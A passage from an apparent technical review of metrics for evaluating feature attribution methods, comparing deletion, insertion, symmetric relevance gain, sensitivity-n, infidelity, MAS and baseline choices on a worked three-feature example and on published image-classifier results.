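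Comprehensiveness and sufficiency with a fixed k ignore even the order within the top k. Zhao and Aletras give an example in which two attributions both select "like" and "movie", rank them differently, and receive the same result. A good result on an order-based metric is therefore evidence only for how the scores rank the features by importance.

### Insertion is LeRF removal in reverse

Adding the top k features to an empty input produces the same input as removing the bottom n − k from the full input. Insertion therefore goes through the same inputs as LeRF removal in the opposite order, so the areas under their curves are equal. For the ranking (x3, x1, x2), insertion gives outputs of 0, 2, 2 and 5, and LeRF removal gives 5, 2, 2 and 0.

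*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* states that this identity holds only if both tests use the same removal operator and continue until no features remain to add or remove. If each test stopped after 15% of the pixels, LeRF removal would use only nearly complete images, while insertion would use only nearly empty ones.

Deletion and insertion are the same removal test run from opposite ends of the ranking, but researchers usually change the removal operator as well. Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with a constant value for deletion but start from a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. The blurred copy avoids the sharp edges that appear when regions are inserted on a plain canvas, where an oval region might look like a balloon to the classifier. They don't use blur for deletion because blurring a small region removes too little, and a good classifier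 can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. Møller and colleagues still describe this pairing as the standard in 2026.

The pairing makes conflicting results hard to interpret. If one method has a better deletion score and another a better insertion score, the difference might come from the direction of removal or from the change between a constant value and blur. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that deletion favours maps that mark a small region sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which add useful secondary information. The paper also treats deletion as the better metric because the early inputs stay close to the original photograph. Testing the explanation about map shape properly would require running both directions with both removal operators, which gives four areas instead of two.

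Papers use the term "deletion" for different metrics. Møller and colleagues show that their insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 when both use the same removal operator. But their deletion formula removes the least relevant features first, so the result does not apply to Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion score.

### Why deletion and insertion conflict

The two directions can disagree even when both use the same removal operator. This happens in the running example, where removal always means setting a feature to 0. The scores below are sums over the four steps, not divided by 4.

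| Ranking | Produced by | Outputs during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | Shapley values | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 8 | 0, 2, 2, 5 | 9 |
| x1, x2, x3 | LRP 0-rule | 5, 2, 2, 0 | 9 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 8 |
| x1, x3, x2 | neither | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 7 | 0, 0, 2, 5 | 7 |

Swapping x1 and x2 changes nothing, so these rows cover all six possible rankings. The best ranking for deletion is the worst for insertion.

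The cause is the interaction between x1 and x2. Removing either feature eliminates the pair's contribution, but insertion has to add both to restore it. The best order for deletion removes x1 first, which lowers the output by 3, then x3, which lowers it by 2, and leaves x2 for last because it has no effect without x1. The same order is poor for insertion, because x1 is added first but contributes nothing until x2 is added at the end.

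Hama and colleagues give a general formula. They split the function into the effects of single features and the interactions of groups, and show that an interaction counts only from the step at which its last member changes. For the running example, the sums are

insertion = 2·(4 − position of x3) + 3·(4 − later position of x1 and x2)

deletion = 2·(position of x3) + 3·(earlier position of x1 and x2)

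The only real difference is between "later" and "earlier". If either x1 or x2 alone were enough to add the 3, the roles would reverse, because insertion would need only one of them and deletion would have to remove both.

If a function has no interactions between features, ordering them by Shapley value is best for both insertion and deletion. Hama and colleagues extend this to any increasing function of a sum of separate feature effects, including logistic regression. With interactions, the Shapley order may not be best. In the table it is best for insertion but not for deletion, and Hama and colleagues construct a case where it fails on insertion too. For example, if three features add 3, 2 and 1 separately, but the first two overlap and add only 3.5 together, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. That order has an insertion sum of 11, and moving the third feature ahead of the second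 raises it to 11.5.

A ranking that picks the best features at every step may also not exist. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the highest insertion area contains the best subset of every size if those subsets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. They are not nested in the running example, because the best single feature to keep is x3, with an output of 2, but the best pair is x1 and x2, with an output of 3. A ranking that achieved both would have an insertion sum of 10, but the highest sum any ranking can reach is 9.

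### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the two directions into the *symmetric relevance gain*:

symmetric relevance gain = LeRF area − MoRF area

A higher score is better. With the sums in the table, the Shapley order gets 9 − 8 = 1, the 0-rule order gets 8 − 9 = −1, and the order (x1, x3, x2) gets 0.

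Blücher and colleagues derive the measure by comparing each area with R, the average area for random rankings. The MoRF area should be below R and the LeRF area above it, so the two gains are R − MoRF area and LeRF area − R. Adding the gains cancels R and leaves LeRF area − MoRF area. In the running example, R is 8, and the Shapley order gains 0 under MoRF and 1 under LeRF.

The cancellation is useful because R depends on the removal operator. If the output is a probability, the MoRF gain cannot exceed R and the LeRF gain cannot exceed 1 − R. An operator that leaves the classifier confident after random removals gives MoRF more room to separate good rankings from bad ones, and LeRF less. The combined gain cannot exceed 1, whatever R is. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, it gave fewer conflicting rankings across removal operators.

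The idea had appeared before. Blücher and colleagues credit Samek and colleagues with a similar measure in an appendix, which later work did not adopt. *Poly-CAM* (2022) proposed an equivalent measure, insertion minus deletion, with a blurred image as the baseline for both.

Combining the areas also loses information. The ranking (x1, x3, x2) gets 0, the average for random rankings, although it is the best possible ranking for deletion. Someone who wants to know which features the output depends on would do better to look at the deletion score alone. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* recommends running only one direction because its MoRF and LeRF results were strongly correlated, so the second direction added too little to justify the extra computation. Running only one direction is riskier when features interact strongly, as x1 and x2 do.

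### Patch size

Image tests often remove patches instead of single pixels, and rank each patch by the average score of its pixels. Suppose x1 and x2 form one patch. Its average is 1.5 with the Shapley values, so x3 still ranks first, but 3 with the 0-rule, which puts the patch first.

| First patch removed under MoRF | MoRF sum | LeRF sum | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 (Shapley values) | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 | 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 | −1 |
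| x1 and x2 (0-rule) | 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 | 1 |

The 0-rule now beats the Shapley values, the reverse of the result for single features. Deletion and insertion also agree, because the test can no longer separate the pair. If the test summed the scores in each patch instead of averaging them, the pair would rank first under the Shapley values too.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* compares pixel deletion with a version that removes about 100 segments per image. A method that finds a few critical pixels should do well on the first, and one that finds the right regions should do well on the second. The paper also found that coarse maps, such as those of Kernel SHAP on superpixels, and fine maps, such as those of DeepSHAP, did well on different metrics, and suggests that the difference in coarseness may be the reason. However, a match between the coarseness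 of the map and the size of the removed patches cannot fully explain the results, because on ImageNet, GradCAM, which enlarges a coarse map from a late layer of the network, beat DeepSHAP on most metrics but clearly lost on the segment-based one.

### Signed or absolute scores

LRP and SHAP give negative scores to features that lower the output. A test can rank these features last, or it can take absolute values and rank all features by the strength of their effect in either direction. RISE scores are never negative when the output is a probability, so in that case the choice affects LRP and SHAP but not RISE.

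If the signs of the scores are right, ranking features by signed score should lower the deletion sum. For example, the model 3·x1 − 2·x2 + x3 outputs 2 at (1, 1, 1). Removing features in order of signed score (x1, x3, x2) gives a deletion sum of 2 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. Removing them in order of absolute score (x1, x2, x3) raises the sum to 2.

But absolute values can improve results on real networks. Blücher and colleagues tested gradient times input, which equals the LRP 0-rule in ReLU networks, on ResNet50 with 25 superpixels. Its symmetric relevance gain was 0.05 with signed scores and 0.19 with absolute values. For Integrated Gradients, the gain rose only from 0.23 to 0.24. Signed scores may do worse because positive and negative pixel scores cancel when the test averages them over a superpixel, leaving mostly noise.

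### Logits or probabilities

A classifier first computes an unbounded number, called a *logit*, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues measure probabilities, while *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* measures logits.

Suppose f in the running example is a logit, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(4 − f)). Outputs of 5, 3, 2 and 0 become 0.73, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.02. The Shapley order now has a deletion sum of 1.04 and an insertion sum of 0.99, and the 0-rule order has 0.99 and 1.04. The 0-rule order, which was worse on both tests before, is now better on both, because an output of 3 now counts for more than twice as much as an output of 2, which favours keeping x1 and x2 together.

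A class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes, so removing a patch can lower the probability of "horse" by raising the logit for "car", even if the "horse" logit stays the same. Conversely, the logit for one class can barely move while the predicted class changes. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* therefore adds a metric that counts how many top-ranked pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes.

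### Step size and stopping point

Removing pixels one at a time would take too many model runs, so tests remove them in batches. *Poly-CAM* uses 224 steps of 224 pixels. Large steps can hide differences between rankings. In the running example, if the test removes the first two features together, the rankings (x3, x1, x2) and (x1, x3, x2) get identical deletion scores.

Another way to save runs is to evaluate a random sample of points on the curve. Møller and colleagues prove a limit on how often the resulting error exceeds a given size. For a probability output, 200 random points give an error above 0.1 in at most about 4% of cases. With the same number of points, the formula gives no guarantee that the error stays below 0.02, so it can't confirm the ranking of two methods whose scores are that close.

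Some tests also stop early, partly to avoid images too unlike the training data. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that used only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. In the running example, the 0-rule order is ahead after one removal, with a deletion sum of 7 against 8 for the Shapley order, but the Shapley order is ahead after two, with 8 against 9.

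### Ties

When features have equal scores, the software has to choose an order for them. The LRP gamma rule with γ = 1 scores the running example (2, 2, 2), so its deletion sum could be 7, 8 or 9, the full range of possible results, depending only on how the test breaks ties. Kernel SHAP on superpixels gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, which creates thousands of ties in a test that removes single pixels. Breaking ties by pixel position would remove each superpixel row by row, while breaking them at random would remove scattered pixels within it, and a classifier may react differently to the two.

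Møller and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, but the insertion identity still holds only if the LeRF order is the exact reverse of the MoRF order. If the software instead sorts the scores again from lowest to highest and breaks ties by feature number both times, then for the scores (2, 2, 2) it removes x1, x2 and x3 in that order in both tests. Both sums are then 9, so the symmetric relevance gain is 0. Reversing the MoRF order gives a LeRF sum of 8 and a gain of −1.

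## Metrics that test the size of the scores

Order-based metrics use only the ranking of the scores, not their size. Other metrics treat the scores as predictions of how much the output will fall when features are removed. If x1 and x2 score 1.5 each, removing both should lower the output by 3. These metrics differ in which features they remove and in how they compare the predicted falls with the actual ones.

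### Completeness, sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation

An attribution is *complete* if it satisfies the Shapley value's efficiency axiom, which for a baseline x′ is:

Σ_i φ_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness tests whether the scores sum to the correct total, and it can reveal real failures. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 but is flat at the input. The gradient there is 0, so gradient scores sum to 0 instead of 1. But completeness does not test how an attribution divides the total. In the running example, the Shapley values pass and the LRP 0-rule scores (3, 3, 2) fail because they sum to 8 instead of 5, but (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) also pass.

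Ancona and colleagues extend the requirement to smaller removals. An attribution satisfies *sensitivity-n* if, for every subset S of n features,

Σ_{i∈S} φ_i = f(x) − f(x without S)

When n is the total number of features, this condition is completeness. When n is 1, each feature's score must equal the fall in output from removing that feature alone, known as its *leave-one-out* score. Few attributions meet the condition exactly, so Ancona and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the summed scores of the removed features and the fall in output. They drew 100 random subsets for each n, up to about 80% of the features, and averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs.

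*Faithfulness correlation* is nearly the same metric. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it for one fixed subset size and any baseline:

faithfulness correlation = corr_{|S|=n}( Σ_{i∈S} φ_i , f(x) − f(x without S) )

Faithfulness correlation is high when the summed scores of a subset of features rise and fall in proportion to the change in output when that subset is removed. Bhatt and colleagues estimate it from random subsets and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate. With 100 subsets, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1 on a single input.

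A correlation does not change if every score doubles. With a fixed subset size, it also does not change if every score rises by 100, because every sum rises by the same amount. Scores of (101.5, 101.5, 102) would therefore have the same correlation as the Shapley values, although they predict the actual falls very badly.

Removing scattered pixels from a photograph may barely affect the output. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* proposes removing random segments instead, and found that this gave a better signal-to-noise ratio on high-dimensional datasets. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, using the summed scores of any set of text sources to predict the effect of removing them. It also uses an order-based test, which measures the fall in log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources are removed.

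### Removing one feature or two

Sensitivity-n can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders when only n changes:

| Features removed | Actual fall in output | Sum of LRP 0-rule scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| x1, x3 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| x2, x3 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

With n = 1, the correlation with the actual falls is +1 for the 0-rule scores and −1 for the Shapley values. With n = 2, the two correlations swap. The model, baseline and attributions are the same in both cases.

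This happens because removing single features and adding them give different results, as the running example showed at the start. Removing two of three features leaves one, so the removed scores sum to the total of all the scores minus the remaining feature's score, and the fall in output is 5 minus the output with only that feature. The correlation for n = 2 therefore equals the correlation between the scores and the outputs from keeping one feature, which are 0, 0 and 2. In general, the metric tests behaviour near the full input when n is small and near the baseline when n is large.

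The correlations are exactly +1 and −1 because x1 and x2 are interchangeable and there are only three subsets of each size. Real data give less extreme values, but in all of Ancona and colleagues' experiments, the correlation for leave-one-out scores also fell steadily as n increased. They recommended Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effect of many features. On one handwritten digit, removing pixels in leave-one-out order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order did better.

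They also prove that none of the methods they compared can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. The reason applies to any attribution method. For n = 1, each feature's score must equal the fall in output when that feature alone is removed. For n = 2, the fall from removing a pair must then equal the sum of the two single falls, which is impossible if the features interact. In the running example, the single falls for x1 and x2 add up to 6, but removing both lowers the output by only 3. A shallow network for film reviews behaved almost linearly, and all the methods had almost the same high correlation on it at nearly every n.

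Combining the subset sizes into a single result hides the reversal. Across all six rows of the table, the correlation is 0.77 for the Shapley values and 0.63 for the 0-rule scores.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error:

infidelity = E_I[ (Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is a random change to the input, and Iᵀφ multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Lower infidelity is better, and it requires scores that predict the size of each change in output, so scores that are only proportional to the change do worse. The user chooses the distribution of I, which could remove random subsets of features, move the whole input to a baseline, or add noise.

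The formula treats a score as a rate of change per unit of the feature. LRP and SHAP scores are contributions, so they first have to be divided by the feature's distance from the baseline. In the running example that distance is always 1. The infidelities are:

| Scores for x1, x2, x3 | One feature removed | Two removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP 0-rule: 3, 3, 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley values: 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
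| RISE with p = 0.5: 2.5, 2.5, 2.75 | 0.35 | 1.38 | 7.56 |
| Built for pairs: 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

A different method scores best in each column. The type of error also matters. The 0-rule scores and the Shapley values have the same average infidelity, 1.5, over the six removals of one or two features, although the Shapley values have the higher correlation over the same six.

RISE scores are expected outputs, so their sum over thousands of pixels would far exceed the output being explained. Subtracting the expected output when each feature is absent therefore matters for these metrics, although it made no difference to the ranking. A benchmark may report a poor infidelity for RISE only because it tested the raw scores instead of these differences.

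For images, Yeh and colleagues argue that removing random pixels loses little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so they remove squares instead. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Kernel SHAP had an infidelity of 5.78, against 16.03 for Integrated Gradients and 15.99 for the plain gradient. An attribution optimised for square removal had 2.27. When they switched to SHAP's own distribution of subsets, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation had a lower infidelity (0.15) than Integrated Gradients (0.24), even though its maps barely depend on much of what the network has learned.

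They also tested whether maps with low infidelity help people see what a classifier relies on. Sixteen participants saw attribution maps for two classifiers, one relying on a picture of a bird or frog and the other on its caption, and guessed which part each classifier used. They were right 88% of the time with the map optimised for infidelity and 47% to 53% of the time with the other maps. But the optimised map came from changing the left or right half of the image, and the picture filled one half and the caption the other, so that method, unlike the others, was given the two candidate regions in advance.

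### Monotonicity

Several different tests are called *monotonicity*. In Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, it is a rank correlation:

monotonicity = ρ(|φ_i|, e_i), where e_i = E[ℓ(f(x), f(x with feature i redrawn))]

The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction moves when the value of feature i is unknown and the others stay fixed. The metric is higher when features whose values matter more to an accurate prediction have larger absolute scores. It uses only the order of these scores, which it compares with the effects of individual features instead of a removal curve. Suppose each feature in the running example is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and ℓ is the squared error. The expected losses are then 4.5, 4.5 and 2, so the metric is +1 for the 0-rule scores and −1 for the Shapley values.

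*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents the software toolkit AI Explainability 360, uses the same name for a different test. This test starts from the baseline and adds the features with positive scores, from lowest to highest. An attribution scores well if the output keeps rising. In the running example, adding features in any order never lowers the output, so the test can't be used to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

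The toolkit's *faithfulness* metric is −corr(φ_i, p_i), where p_i is the output with feature i removed. The fall in output is a constant minus p_i, so this metric is the same as the sensitivity-1 correlation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, distinguishes *monotonic-decrease*, which tests whether removing more important features lowers the output more, from *monotonic-increase*, which tests whether adding them to the baseline has more influence. With single features, the 0-rule scores get +1 on the first and −1 on the second, and the Shapley values get the reverse, so a reported "monotonicity" is hard to interpret without the formula.

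### Each metric has its own best attribution

The attribution with the lowest infidelity can be calculated. Setting the derivative of infidelity with respect to φ to zero gives

E[I·Iᵀ]·φ = E[I·(f(x) − f(x − I))]

This is a least-squares regression that predicts the change in output from the changes in the features. Its solution depends on the distribution of I. If each I removes one feature, the solution is the leave-one-out scores. If each I removes two of the three features in the running example, the solution is (1.5, 1.5, 3.5). If I is equally likely to be any of those six removals, the solution is (2.1, 2.1, 2.6), which has an infidelity of 0.6, compared with 1.5 for both the 0-rule and the Shapley values.

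Yeh and colleagues derive several existing methods in this way. If the metric is the weighted squared error that Kernel SHAP minimises, exact Shapley values are the best possible attribution by construction. A similar result holds for RISE if the expected output with a feature masked is subtracted from that feature's score. When the masks keep each feature independently, these differences are the slopes of the best linear fit to the outputs, with a free constant term.

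| Best attribution | Changes over which it minimises squared error | Scores in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | removing one feature | 3, 3, 2 |
| Gradient | very small changes to one feature | 3, 3, 2 |
| Shapley values | subsets weighted by the Shapley kernel, with the total matched exactly | 1.5, 1.5, 2 |
| RISE differences | independent masks with keep-probability p | 3p, 3p, 2 |
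| Any complete attribution | removing everything | any scores that sum to 5 |

The condition on the total matters for the Shapley values. The kernel gives the full set infinite weight, which no sampling distribution can reproduce. In the running example, leaving out the full set while keeping equal weights on the other six removals changes the best scores to (2.1, 2.1, 2.6).

LRP's 0-rule fits the table because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. Yeh and colleagues do not derive such a metric for the gamma or alpha-beta rules. A squared-error comparison may therefore include the metric that defines SHAP but no equivalent for the version of LRP being tested.

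Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics as combinations of three choices: which changed inputs to use, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. They apply this framework to a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers for explaining loan rejections. American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the procedure names the k factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved profile. For a fixed k, the procedure ranks the possible notices exactly as a faithfulness correlation would if it weighted subsets by the Shapley kernel. That metric correlates the fall in output when each subset of factors is removed with the share of the named factors that the subset contains.

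In the running example, a notice naming only x3 would have a correlation of 0.45, and one naming only x1 would have 0.15. If the metric removed one feature at a time, the notice naming x1 would score better. We can work out mathematically which metric underlies the procedure, but we still have to justify using that metric by the purpose of the notice.

Order-based metrics also have optima. Møller and colleagues trained their network Ra-NEM directly on the insertion area. They report that its maps also did well on other metrics, including one for stability, and passed the weight-randomisation test. Optimising one metric therefore need not make the others worse, but outperforming other methods on the metric used for training is weak evidence by itself.

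### The no-free-lunch theorem

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves a general limit. It treats an explanation as a simple model g that imitates f around the input. An explanation method chooses g from some class G, usually the linear functions, to minimise the expected loss over its *neighbourhood*, a distribution of changed inputs. Eight methods fit this description, including Kernel SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out scores and gradient times input. RISE is not among the eight, DeepLIFT does not fit, and LRP is covered only where it equals gradient times input.

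The theorem uses the distance between f and the class G:

d(f, G) = min_{g∈G} max_x ℓ(f, g, x)

The quantity d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss that any g in G can achieve over all possible inputs. By the theorem, however well an explanation performs on one neighbourhood, there is another on which its largest loss is at least d(f, G). This is because no g in G has a worst-case loss below d(f, G), so there must be an input where the chosen g's loss is at least d(f, G), and the same bound holds for its largest loss on any neighbourhood containing that input.

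In the running example, let G be the linear functions with a constant term, let the possible inputs be the eight combinations of present and absent features, and measure the absolute error. Together, x1 and x2 add 3 more to the output than the sum of their separate contributions, which a linear function cannot represent. The best linear approximation has an error of 0.75 on each of the four combinations of x1 and x2. Predictions from any set of scores are therefore off by at least 0.75 for at least one of the eight inputs.

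The theorem assumes that the loss is zero only when g matches f throughout the neighbourhood. If f belongs to G, the distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The theorem places no restriction on the second neighbourhood, so it might consist of inputs that nobody cares about, and the bound applies to the worst input, not a typical one. The theorem also doesn't show that the ranking of two methods must reverse, because one method could still beat another on every neighbourhood that people use.

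Han and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with how they altered the features. They explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from country data, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly affect the prediction if the method is good. When they replaced these features with zero, Kernel SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out scores, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. The results were similar for a dataset of home loans.

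One proposed rule for choosing between methods is that an explanation should recover the model f whenever f belongs to G, the class of interpretable models. For a linear model with continuous inputs, this favours the gradient, which returns the weights, over Kernel SHAP, which returns the weights times the inputs. But an example from Ancona and colleagues shows why someone might want either. Suppose capital in ten years will be 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 invested in x1 and $1,000 in x2. The weights show that x2 is the better place for the next dollar, while the products, $105,000 and $10,000, show that most of the capital comes from x1. The rule favours the weights without showing that the reader wants to know where to invest next rather than where the capital comes from.

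*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the harsher argument that a single explanation allows no conclusions about the model's decision function unless one assumes the model is simple or robust. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and recommend reporting those assumptions with every map.

### Combining order and size

Some metrics test the order and the size of the scores together. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, start from the fact that adding a constant to every score leaves the deletion and insertion scores unchanged. Their *magnitude-aligned scoring* (MAS) adds a penalty. After k steps of an insertion test, let MR_k be the model's probability for the class, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let DR_k be the share of the total absolute attribution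 that the inserted features hold:

DR_k = Σ_{i≤k} |φ_i| / Σ_i |φ_i|

MAS insertion = mean(MR_k) − mean(|MR_k − DR_k|)

For deletion, DR_k is the share that remains, and the penalty is added instead of subtracted because a lower score is better. A method does well on MAS when its ranking changes the output early and its scores are proportional to those changes. Adding a constant to every score changes the result, but doubling every score does not. MAS uses the absolute values of negative scores, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

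On a photograph of a warplane, a version of Integrated Gradients had a better ordinary insertion score than Guided Backpropagation, 0.992 against 0.975. But the Integrated Gradients map was noisier and received a larger penalty, 0.183 against 0.067, so MAS reversed the ranking, 0.809 against 0.908. Walker and colleagues present this reversal as the expected result, but the example is awkward because Guided Backpropagation did poorly when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. Walker and colleagues also report that MAS is 4 times more sensitive to changes in an attribution than existing metrics, 2 times more consistent, and 1.6 times less affected by the baseline. A metric could have all of these useful properties and still measure the wrong thing.

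In the running example, using sums over the four steps and leaving out the final clipping and rescaling, MAS gives:

| Scores for x1, x2, x3 | MAS insertion (higher is better) | MAS deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 | 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 |
| RISE with p = 0.5: 2.5, 2.5, 2.75 | 1.8 − 0.32 = 1.48 | 1.6 + 0.37 = 1.97 |
| LRP 0-rule: 3, 3, 2 | 1.6 − 0.525 = 1.075 | 1.8 + 0.375 = 2.175 |
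| 3, 0, 2 | 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2 | 1.4 + 0 = 1.4 |

The Shapley values and the RISE scores tie on every order-based metric, but MAS separates them. Insertion and deletion still conflict, since the scores in the last row are the best for deletion and the worst for insertion.

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) introduces SaCo, a metric that uses the scores to guide comparisons between groups of pixels and their effects on the prediction. Unlike the existing metrics tested in the paper, SaCo identified random scores as uninformative, and its results did not depend on the order of removal.

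*FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new form of Integrated Gradients, still uses MAS, with a blurred image as the reference and only on photographs where the classifier is more confident than on the blurred version. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) uses attribution metrics to generate the maps themselves, so the maps depend on the metric chosen. In the running example, an attribution built to minimise MAS deletion would be (3, 0, 2) or (0, 3, 2), either of which gives one of two interchangeable features all the credit for the pair.

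## What counts as removing a feature

All the results for the running example so far depend on defining removal as setting a feature to 0. A different definition can reverse a ranking even for a linear model, where features don't interact and deletion and insertion favour the same order.

For the model f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 with a baseline of zero, feature i contributes w_i·x_i to the output. The LRP 0-rule and the Shapley value both give feature i that score, while RISE gives it p·f(x) + (1 − p)·w_i·x_i, where p is the probability of keeping a feature. The RISE scores differ from the other two but rank the features in the same order, so no metric based only on that order can distinguish the three methods on this model.

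With a baseline b, replacing feature i lowers the output by w_i·(x_i − b_i), whichever other features have already gone. The deletion sum is lowest when the largest falls come first, so the best order sorts the features by w_i·(x_i − b_i). The same order is best for insertion. If w = (1, 3) and x = (4, 1), the output is 7 and the results are:

| Baseline | Contributions of x1, x2 | Deletion, x1 first | Deletion, x2 first | Insertion, x1 first | Insertion, x2 first |
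|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4, 3 | 7 + 3 + 0 = 10 | 7 + 4 + 0 = 11 | 0 + 4 + 7 = 11 | 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 |
| (3, 0) | 1, 3 | 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 | 7 + 4 + 3 = 14 | 3 + 4 + 7 = 14 | 3 + 6 + 7 = 16 |

Ranking x1 first scores better on both tests with the baseline (0, 0) and worse on both with (3, 0). Neither baseline is wrong. If x1 is usually about 3, using (3, 0) compares this input with a typical one, and the value of x1 here is only slightly unusual.

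With the baseline (3, 0), the Shapley values are 1 and 3, and RISE would also rank x2 first if its masks replaced hidden features with the baseline values. LRP's 0-rule has no baseline setting and still gives 4 and 3, so LRP would score worse than the other two methods on a metric that used (3, 0), even though its scores are not wrong about the model. In an image classifier's input, zero usually stands for the average colour, so the 0-rule on a linear model would match a metric that replaces pixels with that colour, but not one that replaces them with black.

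The baseline also affects whether features interact. In the running example, the interaction between x1 and x2 disappears with the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0), because replacing either one lowers the output by 1.5 and replacing both lowers it by 3. The Shapley order (x3, x1, x2) then beats the 0-rule order (x1, x2, x3) both on deletion, where lower is better (9.5 to 10.5), and on insertion, where higher is better (10.5 to 9.5). The two tests agree under this baseline, so their earlier conflict came from the baseline as much as from the function.

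### Eleven baselines on real classifiers

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) state two propositions about linear models. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out scores and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score. When removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are supposed to be the best methods.

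The noise result has the wrong sign. The noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, which changes the output by +0.5·w_i, so the deletion sum is lowest when the features with the smallest weights are removed first. In the example above, the gradient ranks x2 first, for an expected deletion sum of 7 + 8.5 + 9 = 24.5. The opposite order gives 7 + 7.5 + 9 = 23.5, which is better. The proposition would hold if removal subtracted the noise. The main point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone when noise is added and on the weights times the inputs in the other case.

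Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs. Their 11 baselines included single colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another, while the insertion ranking stayed fairly stable. On a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was slightly less stable than on ResNet50.

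Picard and colleagues argue against treating insertion's stable ranking as a point in its favour. They used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each altered image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of insertion's score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of deletion's score came from images closer to the training data. Because insertion starts from an image made entirely of the baseline, they think it favours whichever method brings the image close to the training data in the fewest steps, whatever the baseline. The linear example supports their doubt, because its insertion ranking reverses with the baseline just as its deletion ranking does.

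The goal is a baseline that removes information while keeping the image close to the training data. Among the ready-made baselines, those that removed more information also pushed images further out of distribution. Most of them also weren't neutral, since ResNet50 often predicted some class with confidence even when the baseline filled the whole image.

### When the method and the metric remove features in the same way

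SHAP and RISE compute their scores by removing features, and they may use the same removal operator as the metric. If so, they have already measured how the model responds to the kind of altered input used in the metric. On a linear model, this guarantees the best possible feature order. LRP never alters the input, so it cannot benefit in this way, and some wins for SHAP and RISE over LRP might come from the shared operator.

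Blücher and colleagues ran the best test of this for Shapley values. They divided each photograph into 25 superpixels and measured symmetric relevance gain (the LeRF area minus the MoRF area) on ResNet50. The metric filled in each removed superpixel from the surrounding pixels.

| Method | How the method removes superpixels | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | same as the metric | 0.47 |
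| Shapley values | average colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | not at all | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, which removes one superpixel from the full image | same as the metric | 0.33 |
| ArchAttribute, which adds one superpixel to an empty image | same as the metric | 0.25 |

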